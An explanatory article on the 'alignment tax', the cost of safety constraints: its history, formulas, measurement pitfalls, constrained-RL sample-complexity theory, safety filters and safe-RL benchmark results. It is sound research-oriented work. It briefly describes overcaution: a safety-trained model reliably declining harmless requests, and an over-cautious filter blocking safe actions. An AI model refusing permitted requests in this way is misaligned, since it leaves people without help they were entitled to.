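# Measuring the Alignment Tax: How Safety Constraints Affect Learning, and Whether the Cost Weakens Safeguards

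## What the alignment tax is and how to measure it

The alignment tax, which many papers call the "safety tax", is what developers spend or lose by making an AI system safe instead of building a similar system without the safeguards. The safer system may perform worse, learn more slowly, require more spending on staff and computing power, or be released later. The definition on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers discuss AI safety, includes developers' time, extra computing and lost performance.

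If the tax is zero, a developer gives up nothing by making the system safe and has no reason to release an unsafe one. If the tax is total, the safeguards remove everything useful about the system, and the developer must choose between an unsafe system and none. Most real cases fall in between. Some taxes are negative, meaning that the safer system performs better or learns faster than the system without the safeguard (the baseline).

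### Origin of the term

The idea is a little older than the name. In *aligning adds time*, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, argued that safety would make a project take longer. He compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one that cuts every corner and one careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of producing an advanced AI that is aligned. He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the reckless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three, and if it took ten, at least twelve. He drew mostly on examples from other kinds of engineering, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost 100 times the usual amount per line. These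 examples make it plausible that reliability takes time, but they aren't measurements of AI projects, and the 50% is his judgement.

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "alignment tax" in a talk at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk as the first recorded use and notes that Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", and by an aligned system he meant one that tries to do what its operator wants. He posted the slides that October in *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019). The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that the main slide applied the tax only to alignment, not to making AI competent or coping with its effects on society. Researchers now use the term more broadly, including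 when they stop a robot from hitting obstacles or train a chatbot to decline harmful requests.

Christiano distinguished two responses. Developers and governments can accept the tax, either because each is convinced they should or because they have agreed with one another to do so. Researchers can also reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easy to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms already in use.

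### Performance, development and time

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, separates three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is a loss of ability on some task, relative to the unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has completed only its initial training on text, into a version aligned well enough to release. Leike cared about the size of all three because he expected them to put companies at a disadvantage in competitive markets.

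In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) had drawn a similar distinction between how well a system performs, what it costs and how soon it can exist. Kokotajlo's cost category includes the expense of running the system, whereas Leike's development tax covers only the expense of aligning it.

Leike gave rough estimates for two of his categories. He guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's first model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time he wrote, the team could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing code and data. He did not expect this speed to last, because developers will need new training methods once models do work that people struggle to judge, and the infrastructure for those methods did not yet exist.

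Leike also thought that most of the development cost would stay the same whatever the size of the model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, has since measured one part of that cost, the computing power needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target. For a family of text classifiers under adversarial attack, the computing power needed grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. For correcting false answers in a family of chat-type models, it hardly changed with size. Canale did not count salaries, but for computing power, Leike's claim looks right for some risks and too optimistic for others.

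Leike proposed converting the performance tax into money. Suppose the aligned model scores lower on some task, and the developer makes up the difference by using more inference computing, which is the computing power used to answer rather than to train. If it takes T% more inference computing to get back to the old score, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the best. In one of Leike's examples, the system must always use best-of-2, so the tax is 100%. In the other, it must use best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and he wrote that the tax is 4 × 10% = 40%.

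Leike's 40% figure is inconsistent with the 100% figure. On a hundred tasks, the unaligned model writes a hundred answers. The aligned model writes one answer on each of ninety tasks and four on each of the other ten, which makes 130 answers and a tax of 30%. The tax is the share of tasks that need extra sampling multiplied by n − 1, where n is the number of answers sampled on each of those tasks, because the unaligned model would also have written one answer. The 40% is correct only if the system writes a first answer to every task, discards it on the ten difficult ones and samples four more for each, for 140 answers in all.

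A more serious limit is that the conversion assumes sampling can recover what the model lost. If a safety-trained model reliably declines some harmless request, it will decline it four times out of four, and no amount of inference compute will restore the score. Canale suggests converting the lost ability into an equivalent amount of training compute instead, which at least gives a finite number in such cases.

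Authors disagree about what counts as alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes both the complexity of implementing a safety method and any loss of general ability, because both deter developers from adopting the method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) restricts the tax to lost performance and defines it as something safety training "will inevitably" cause. That definition assumes a loss, which only measurement can establish, and rules out a negative tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, takes the sounder position that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume a loss.

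### Reinforcement learning, constraints and filters

Much of the cleanest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent, such as the program that controls a robot, observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the total reward it collects in one episode, from start to finish, is its return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Researchers count experience in environment steps, one step per action.

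An agent that cares only about reward will drive through a hazard if the route is shorter. The usual remedy is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At every step the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, say a cost of 1 whenever it touches an obstacle. Write V(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the most cost the designer will tolerate. The problem is then:

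maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The full definition in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, also discounts future rewards and costs in both totals. A reward or cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The limit applies to the expected total cost, so an agent that has a total cost of 0 in half its episodes and 40 in the other half averages 20 and satisfies a limit of 25.

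When even one failure is unacceptable, designers can use a safety filter instead. The filter checks whether the agent's proposed action would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, and if so, replaces it with a safe one. For example, a filter on a car heading for a wall has to brake while the car can still stop. Unlike a CMDP method, which changes the policy the agent learns, a filter can be added to any policy, including a bad one.

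### How developers train a language model

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Post-training teaches it to do both. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts. Next, people compare the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the vocabulary above, the language model is the policy and its answer is the action. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, which is called direct preference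 optimisation.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests or otherwise behave safely. It uses the same methods as the rest of post-training, and often the same training runs, so any loss in capability it causes is hard to isolate. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The result depends heavily on which model is used for the "before" score.

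### Two formulas and a worked example

A safeguard can lower the level an agent finally reaches, or delay its arrival there, or both. Let B be the baseline's final return and S the safe agent's. Then:

performance tax = (B − S) / B

For speed, choose a level of return that both agents reach. If the baseline needs n steps to get there and the safe agent needs m:

sample-efficiency tax = (m − n) / n

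Suppose an unconstrained agent ends at a return of 100 and passes 80 after 1.0 million steps, while a constrained agent ends at 90 and passes 80 after 1.5 million steps. The performance tax is 10%, and the sample-efficiency tax at a return of 80 is 50%. Reporting only one of these numbers would be misleading. The sample-efficiency tax also depends on the return level chosen. At 95 it has no finite value, because the constrained agent never reaches that return.

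The lost 10 points can have two sources. Some may be lost to the constraint, because no policy that obeys it can earn them. The rest are lost to the training method, which failed to find a permitted policy that would have earned them. If the best permitted policy in the example earns 95, each source accounts for 5 points. Better algorithms can recover only the points lost to the method. The designer has to loosen the constraint to recover any of the others.

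This tidy split treats the baseline's 100 as the best return possible. Real baselines usually fall short of the best. Suppose a perfect unconstrained policy would earn 104. The price of the constraint is then 9, the loss from the method is still 5, and the baseline has a shortfall of its own of 4:

measured loss = price of the constraint + loss from the method − baseline's shortfall = 9 + 5 − 4 = 10

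A constraint only removes options, so it cannot raise the best achievable expected return. If a constrained agent earns a higher expected return than its baseline, the baseline must have fallen short of its best possible return by more than the loss from the constraint and the constrained agent's own training shortfall combined. The constraint may still help a developer who has to use the same imperfect training methods.

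Neither formula measures how safe the safe agent is, so it is hard to rank a method that loses 5% of return and halves accidents against one that loses 15% and eliminates them. Canale addresses this by fixing a safety target first and then measuring the ability lost in reaching it.

### Measurement traps

**A weak or badly tuned baseline.** The tax is a difference between two training runs, so poor tuning of either one distorts it. Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push a block to a goal, using three constrained methods built on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Changing one general PPO setting, which limits how far each update can move the policy, raised the methods' reward from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Against a hypothetical baseline that earned 100, the tax would have dropped from around 70% to 19%, although the safety requirement had not changed.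 Poor tuning of the baseline has the opposite effect and makes a safeguard appear to have no tax, so both agents need the same tuning effort.

Measurements of the tax also need enough repetitions, because runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce very different scores. Across eight tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval around an average score extended about 40% either way with three runs and 22% with five. A true tax of 10% could easily go undetected with either number of runs.

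For language models, the baseline is often hard to choose. Leike reports that people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. An assistant's tax can therefore be strongly negative when measured against a base model, because the same post-training also taught the assistant to be helpful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing each safety-trained model with a reference that has had no safety training, on harmless requests where a helpful answer is both safe and expected. The comparison also cancels out weaknesses that predate safety training, such as a poor command of some language. Ideally, the reference would have had the same helpfulness training as the model it is compared with, but no safety training.

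**A constraint that does not bind.** A constraint binds if the best unconstrained behaviour would break it. If it does not bind, obeying it does not lower the best achievable reward, so a tax near zero does not show how much reward is lost when safety does constrain behaviour. In CRAX, unconstrained PPO stayed within the cost limit on the easiest level of two tasks, one with a humanoid moving under a height limit and the other with a two-legged walker stepping between hazard zones. Any gap in reward between PPO and the constrained methods on those tasks therefore does not measure the reward given up for safety.

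On the humanoid task, an unconstrained agent trained with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), did break the limit. PPO may have looked safe only because it had not learned the behaviour that the limit forbids. The constrained agents' scores are consistent with this, since SAC scored 4,988 and PPO 2,719, both within the limit. At least 2,269 points of the constrained PPO agent's shortfall, or 45% of the SAC agent's score, therefore came from the method rather than the limit. Checking whether the baseline breaks the constraint is a sensible first step, but a weak baseline can also pass that check.

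**Percentages of a scale with an arbitrary zero.** Designers choose reward scales for convenience. Several CRAX tasks, for example, pay a constant bonus for every step on which the robot stays upright. If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward leaves the ranking of policies untouched, yet it changes the percentage. Here are the two agents from the worked example again, in episodes of 1,000 steps:

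| Constant added per step | Baseline's return | Constrained agent's return | Performance tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| +0.1 | 200 | 190 | 5% |
| +1 | 1,100 | 1,090 | 0.9% |
| −0.095 | 5 | −5 | 200% |

The agents behave identically in every row. One fix is to report (B − S) / (B − R), where R is a reference score, such as the return of an agent that acts at random. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change this ratio. If random actions earn 20 in the first row, the tax is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Test scores for language models need the same adjustment. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice exam, so a model that falls from 75% to 70% loses a tenth of its margin over guessing.

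Sometimes performance can be measured in a unit with a true zero, such as goals reached. In one episode of CRAX's navigation task, the unconstrained agent went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent steered around most of them and reached 31, or 6% fewer. That percentage doesn't depend on any bonus the designers might have added to the reward.

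## Theory: when a constraint must slow learning

An experiment can show that a constrained agent learned more slowly than its baseline. It can't show whether a better algorithm would have avoided the delay, but theorems sometimes can. For CMDPs, the answer depends mostly on whether the finished policy may exceed the cost limit by a small amount. The constraint adds almost nothing to the data an agent needs in the worst case if a small excess is allowed, but it can multiply that amount by a hundred or more, whatever the algorithm, if no excess is allowed.

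### Sample complexity

Sample complexity is the amount of experience an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within some tolerance ε of the best. If the best policy has an expected return of 60 and ε is 1, the algorithm must find a policy with an expected return of at least 59. Success can't be guaranteed with certainty because an unlucky run of data can mislead any learner.

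The results for tasks with episodes of fixed length use these symbols:

- S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions.
- H is the number of steps in an episode. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 and a cost between 0 and 1, so both totals lie between 0 and H.
- ε is the tolerance, in units of total reward or total cost.
- d is the limit on expected total cost, as before.
- ζ (zeta) is the Slater constant, the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

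The Slater constant ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. If the limit d is 25 and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve is 15, then ζ is 10. It doesn't measure how much reward the constraint takes away. If standing still has zero expected cost, ζ equals d, however much reward the agent would miss by standing still.

Without any constraint, learning requires on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes in the worst case. Doubling the number of states, S, doubles the requirement. Halving the tolerance, ε, quadruples it, for the same reason that a pollster needs four times as many respondents to halve the margin of error.

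### Small violations or none

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, studied agents that learn online, meaning that they play whole episodes and cannot jump to a state of their choice. They set two standards for the finished policy. Write V* for the expected return of the best policy that obeys the limit. Under relaxed feasibility, the finished policy π must satisfy

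V(π) ≥ V* − ε and C(π) ≤ d + ε

Under strict feasibility, it must satisfy

V(π) ≥ V* − ε and C(π) ≤ d

Their algorithm meets the relaxed standard after about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same order as with no constraint. The strict standard takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, which is H²/ζ² times as many. With 100-step episodes, that ratio is 4 when ζ is 50, 100 when ζ is 10, and 10,000 when ζ is 1.

These ratios can't serve as forecasts, because both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which could differ between the two standards. Both formulas also describe the hardest tasks of a given size, so a particular robot might need far less data than either formula gives. The ratios also differ from the sample-efficiency tax defined earlier, which compares the time two agents take to reach the same return. Here each agent has to come close to its own optimum, and the constrained agent's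 optimum may be lower.

An upper bound like this shows that one algorithm succeeds within a given number of episodes. Showing that the constraint itself is responsible for the extra data requires a lower bound, which holds for every algorithm. Such a bound is easy to prove for relaxed feasibility. If no policy would break the constraint, the problem is the same as an unconstrained one, so the constrained problem is at least as hard in the worst case. The number of episodes needed is of the same order for both problems.

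Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved the lower bound for strict feasibility in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. They studied tasks with discounted rewards and a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Here 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, where γ is the discount factor. The learner needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples under relaxed feasibility and SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. To prove that no algorithm can improve on the strict-feasibility bound, they built a family of SA + 1 tasks that differ only in a few transition probabilities. Any algorithm that reliably returns a safe, near-optimal policy on all of them needs a number of samples on the order of that bound to tell the tasks apart.

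Liu and colleagues derived their lower bound for the online case from the 2022 bound, which covers learners with a simulator. They argued that a learner with a simulator can use it to play out ordinary episodes, so an online algorithm that beat the 2022 bound would also beat it with a simulator, which is impossible. They converted the bound from discounted problems to fixed-length episodes in a single line, without a separate proof, but the overall argument looks sound.

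The same split appears when an agent runs indefinitely and maximizes its average reward per step. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found that strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/ζ², with ζ now measured per step on a scale from 0 to 1. A margin of 0.1 per step gives a factor of 100, just as a margin of 10 over 100 steps did above. Their two lower bounds show that this factor is also unavoidable, although one assumes that the learner samples every state and action equally often.

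*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) provides further evidence that the demand for zero violation causes the penalty. Its algorithm works even when ζ is zero, meaning no policy can get below the limit. When the constraints are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the total reward lost and the total violation both grow only as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average per episode of each shrinks towards zero.

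Real systems usually have several constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the 2022 algorithm to m constraints. The number of samples required grows in proportion to m under relaxed feasibility and to m³ under strict feasibility, so ten constraints would multiply it by 10 or 1,000, respectively. These are only upper bounds, and the growth may come from the method of proof. The paper cites an older algorithm for the relaxed case whose sample requirement grows only with the logarithm of m, but with S² instead of S.

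### Why a narrow margin requires more data

Vaswani and colleagues explain the effect with a choice between two actions. In a version with numbers, an episode consists of one choice, and the cost limit is 50. The bold action earns 100 and costs 60. The careful action earns 0 and costs 40, so ζ is 10. The best permitted policy picks each action half the time, which gives an expected return of 50 and an expected cost of 50, exactly the limit.

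Suppose the learner knows everything except the cost of the careful action, and overestimates it as 41. To keep the estimated cost at 50, it has to choose the careful action 52.6% of the time, and its return falls to 47.4. If it underestimates the cost as 39, it chooses the careful action only 47.6% of the time, and its true cost is about 50.5. Relaxed feasibility with a tolerance of 1 allows that overshoot, but strict feasibility does not.

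The same mistake does less damage when the margin is wider. If the bold action costs 100 and the careful one 0, ζ is 50. Overestimating the careful action's cost by 1, as before, then lowers the learner's return by 0.5 instead of 2.6, because shifting a little probability to the careful action now lowers the cost a lot.

Because it may underestimate costs, a strict learner has to aim below the limit d, at d − Δ. It can do this by following the most careful policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best permitted policy otherwise. This brings the expected cost down to d − Δ or less and, since no episode can earn more than H, lowers the return by at most HΔ/ζ. To keep that loss within ε/2, the learner can set Δ = εζ/(2H), as Liu and colleagues do. With H = 100, ζ = 10 and ε = 1, Δ is 0.05, so the learner must know its costs to within about 0.05. Under relaxed feasibility, Liu and colleagues loosen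 the limit by ε/2, which is 0.5 here, so the learner can tolerate errors ten times larger. Estimates ten times more precise take a hundred times more data, which explains the factor H²/ζ².

The same calculation shows that a designer can meet the original limit with less data by training to the relaxed standard with the limit lowered from d to d − ε (this requires ε to be no larger than ζ). The finished policy may exceed the lowered limit by up to ε, which brings it to d at most, so it meets the original limit strictly. The data requirement is of the same order as for an unconstrained agent, but the policy's return may be lower by up to ε + εH/ζ. In the example, that is 11 points out of a possible 100 when ζ is 10, and 3 points when ζ is 50. The extra data is needed only to combine strict safety with a return close to the best permitted one, and a designer who can't collect that much data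 can accept a larger performance tax instead.

### Safety during training

All of these bounds apply to the policy that the algorithm returns, so the agent may break the limit while it learns. In the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, the total violation over training is bounded but need not be zero, and episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it. The algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it played, including the early ones. That mixture obeys the limit on average, as strict feasibility requires, but a single run could draw a policy that breaks it. This could be acceptable for a delivery robot that may use a fixed amount of battery on average, but not for a surgical robot.

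A learner that starts with no information cannot avoid violations throughout training. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that an agent in an unknown CMDP can't tell that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. For any fixed size of violation, the paper's algorithm instead makes the fraction of episodes with larger violations shrink towards zero.

To do better, researchers assume that the agent begins with a policy known to be safe. The learner in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) repeats this policy until its estimates are good enough to show that small changes to the policy are safe, then improves from there. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues refined the idea in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025). In the simplest version of their algorithm, the agent plays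 the safe policy whenever its uncertainty about that policy is more than half the policy's safety margin. Otherwise it assumes the worst about costs and the best about rewards, and picks the most promising policy that still appears safe. The number of times it falls back on the safe policy grows only logarithmically with the length of training.

Progress is still slower when the safe starting policy has little margin below the limit. Theorists measure this by regret, the total reward an agent misses during learning compared with the best permitted policy. In the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues, regret over K episodes grows as √K/ξ, where ξ is that margin. They cite a lower bound for a simpler problem that includes a 1/ξ² term, so some extra regret is unavoidable when the margin is small. They left open whether an algorithm can remove the 1/ξ factor on √K.

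*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) separates two safety margins that earlier work often treated together: that of the known safe policy and that of the safest policy that exists. In its hard cases, where the known policy has a much smaller margin, the learner must limit its exploration for a number of episodes inversely proportional to the product of the two margins. When the known policy is close to the limit, the learner can try an untested action only rarely, so it learns about that action slowly.

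The strictest standard applies the limit at every step. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) met this standard in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, but only by giving the agent an initial set of safe states and actions and telling it in advance which states each action could lead to, though not how likely each one is. Their lower bound also grows as the safety margin shrinks.

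### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

If prior knowledge of what is safe makes safe learning possible, complete knowledge should make it easier. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case of complete knowledge. It proves that an agent can train behind a perfect safety filter without ever failing, and eventually perform as well as the best policy that never fails.

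The designer first lists the failure states, such as a collision. The largest safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. The car heading for a wall leaves this set as soon as it can no longer stop in time. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is inside. A perfect, or least-restrictive, filter does two things:

- it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one
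- it leaves every safe action unchanged.

The theorem has three parts. First, the agent stays inside the safe set throughout training, whatever it proposes. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges with the filter, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. Third, a policy within ε of the best possible with the filter is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

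The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every training episode starts inside the safe set. The filter, the rewards and the way the world responds to actions must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. The theorem also requires some technical conditions on the sets of states and actions, which ordinary problems satisfy.

The main idea of the proof fits in a small example. In some state, an agent can go left, straight on or right, and going straight on is unsafe. The filter turns "straight on" into "left". An agent behind the filter is therefore choosing the best of left, left and right, while a planner who knows the rules is choosing the best of left and right. The best option is the same. The general argument uses the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the largest achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

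V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the filtered agent can take every safe action and no others. The maximum over filtered proposals therefore equals the maximum over safe actions, and the filtered agent and the safe planner have the same equation. Because γ is less than 1, this equation has only one solution, so both have the same best return.

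### How far the theorem reaches

Oh and colleagues call the belief that safety must limit performance a misconception, but their theorem refutes it only if the comparison is with the best safe policy. A small grid example shows why the choice of comparison matters.

A robot starts in the top-left corner of a grid with three rows and five columns, and its goal is the top-right corner. The middle square of the top row contains broken glass, which damages the robot but doesn't stop it. At each step, the robot either waits or moves one square up, down, left or right. It earns 20 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. A perfect filter blocks only moves onto the glass. An over-cautious filter also blocks moves onto any square that touches the glass, including diagonally.

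| Filter | Shortest route | Return | Loss compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 moves, over the glass | 16 | none |
| Perfect | 6 moves, through the middle row | 14 | 12.5% |
| Over-cautious | 8 moves, through the bottom row | 12 | 25% |

The theorem guarantees that an agent behind the perfect filter can reach 14, the highest score any safe policy can earn. This is 2 points less than the agent could earn without the constraint. The guarantee doesn't cover the over-cautious filter, which blocks a safe shortcut and lowers the highest possible score by another 2 points, however long the agent trains. If the grid had only two rows, that filter would leave the robot no route.

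A perfect filter can also lower the robot's score because it must rule out even very unlikely damage. Suppose the floor is slippery, and one move in a million sends the robot sideways. The shortcut passes directly below the glass, so a slip while moving right could push the robot onto it. A perfect filter must block that move, and the robot must take the eight-move route. A CMDP with a small tolerance for damage would permit the shortcut, which earns 2 more points. Whether avoiding the risk is worth losing those points depends on whether the hazard is a scratch or a death, and the theorem assumes that choice has already been made.

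In practice, designers can seldom build a perfect filter. Such a filter requires the largest safe set, and Oh and colleagues note that the exact method for computing this set cannot handle more than about six continuous state dimensions. The robots in their experiments have at least 40, so they used learned approximations, which the theorem does not cover. They trained the safety policy behind those filters for 2 million steps, and a comparison of final returns does not account for this training. The theorem also does not address how quickly the agent learns, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

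### Why the results do not conflict

The filter theorem at first seems to contradict the lower bound for strict feasibility. Oh and colleagues describe their problem as the limiting case of a CMDP with a cost budget of zero. Costs can't be negative, so when the budget is zero and a safe policy exists, ζ is also zero. The lower bound of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) then diverges, yet the filtered agent learns a safe and near-optimal policy.

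The results differ because the learners start with different knowledge. The learner in the CMDP results has to discover from data how its actions lead to costs, and a narrow margin forces it to estimate those costs very precisely. The filtered agent never has to estimate them, because someone has already worked out which actions are safe and built the answer into its environment. It therefore faces an ordinary task without a constraint. If that task is finite, learning it should take the usual number of episodes, about SAH³/ε², which does not depend on ζ. Building the filter takes additional data and computing power, and if its designer has to learn what is safe by trial and error, some of the difficulty may return at that stage.

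Both sets of results also measure performance against the best policy that obeys the constraint, so they concern the loss from the method in the earlier formula. The sample-complexity bounds give the amount of data needed to reduce this loss to ε, and the filter theorem shows that it can eventually vanish. Neither quantifies the loss from the constraint itself, which depends on the task. That loss can be zero or, as in the two-row grid with a stricter rule, all the reward the agent could have earned.

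## Experiments with constrained agents on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

How much reward a constraint removes depends on the task, so researchers train agents with and without the constraint on the same simulated tasks and compare their scores. Across the eight CRAX tasks, a standard constrained method has a median performance tax of 38% on the easiest level and 77% on the hardest. Picking the best of seven methods for each task lowers these medians to 7% and 47%, so much of the loss comes from the training method.

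### Benchmark tasks

Each benchmark task is a CMDP, with a reward for doing the task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. In CRAX's Point Goal, a simple robot earns reward for moving towards a goal and for reaching it. The goal then reappears elsewhere. The robot incurs a cost whenever it enters a hazard zone, and the cost grows as it goes deeper.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an early benchmark of this kind, has 18 simulated robot tasks. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei explained why the benchmark keeps cost and reward separate. A designer who instead subtracts a penalty for hazards from the reward cannot know before training how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They recommended reporting the final policy's reward and cost,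 along with the average cost over all of training, because an agent trained in the real world can do damage while it learns.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended these tasks after the software connecting Safety Gym to its physics engine lost support. It added new robots, tasks with camera input, multi-agent tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. Much of the same team also released OmniSafe, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

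CRAX runs both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor, at 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's top speed. Tomilin and colleagues ran their full set of experiments in two weeks on one processor and estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year. This speed matters for measuring the tax because it makes repeated runs and careful tuning practical.

### How the methods enforce the limit

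The Lagrangian method puts a price on cost and adjusts the price during training. With V, C and d as before, it looks for a policy that maximises

V(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost and is never negative. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm records rewards and costs.
2. Two neural networks, called critics in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learn to predict future reward and future cost from each state.
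3. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
4. The algorithm changes λ in proportion to the gap between the measured cost and the limit: λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η sets the size of the change.

Suppose d is 25, η is 0.01, λ starts at 0 and the agent's average cost is 45. A shortcut through a hazard earns 3 extra points of reward and adds 10 to the cost. After one update, λ is 0.2 and the penalty for the shortcut is 2, so the shortcut is still worth taking. If the average cost is still 45 at the next update, λ rises to 0.4 and the penalty to 4, and the agent learns to go around the hazard.

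This version reacts late. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty stays at zero until the agent exceeds the limit, and that slow cost estimates add to the delay. The multiplier can then climb too far and make the agent over-cautious, so the cost swings around the limit. A common remedy is a PID controller, a tool from engineering that also responds to how large the excess is now and how fast it is changing. Ji and colleagues found that a PID version spent less of its training far above the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a more general controller that includes the plain and PID versions as special cases.

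Trust-region methods restrict how far each update can move the policy, because estimates of reward and cost become unreliable for policies very different from the one that produced the data. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) picks the update within that region that earns the most reward while keeping the predicted cost under the limit. If no such update exists, it takes a recovery step that lowers cost without regard to reward. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO did worse on Safety Gym than the Lagrangian methods, whose moving penalty seems less well founded.

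Penalty methods subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. PPOCost, the simplest in CRAX, uses a fixed multiple of 1, and its results support the warning about fixed penalties. Its average cost was 151 on the easiest level of the block-pushing task, six times the limit. On the easiest level of a running task with a speed limit, its cost was 1.0, which left nearly all of the permitted cost unused. P3O instead raises its penalty while the agent is over the limit and lowers it otherwise.

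CRAX compares these two with five other safe methods:

- PPOLag, the Lagrangian method built on PPO
- PPOPID, its PID version
- FOCOPS, a trust-region method
- CRPO, which improves reward when the cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it is not
- PPOSauté, which lets the agent observe how much of its cost allowance remains.

### Separating the constraint from the method

Ji and colleagues report each method's reward as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's, so the performance tax is 1 minus that fraction. In their six velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast and incurs a cost for breaking a speed limit. The Lagrangian version of PPO reduced the cost by 98% and lost 45% of the reward.

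Most of that loss probably comes from the constraint itself. With the four-legged Ant robot, seven of eight constrained methods earned between 51% and 55% of PPO's reward. Such different methods are unlikely to fall short by the same amount, so all seven were probably close to the best score the speed limit permits.

Results differed on the navigation tasks. On the first level of Safety-Gymnasium's Point Goal, four methods met the cost limit, with taxes from 28% to 54%. The best policy that meets the limit earns at least as much as the best of these four, so at least 26 points of the 54% tax came from the method rather than the limit. In a task where a car must press the right buttons among obstacles, only two methods met the limit, and the better one earned 1% of PPO's reward, a 99% tax.

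### The tax on eight tasks

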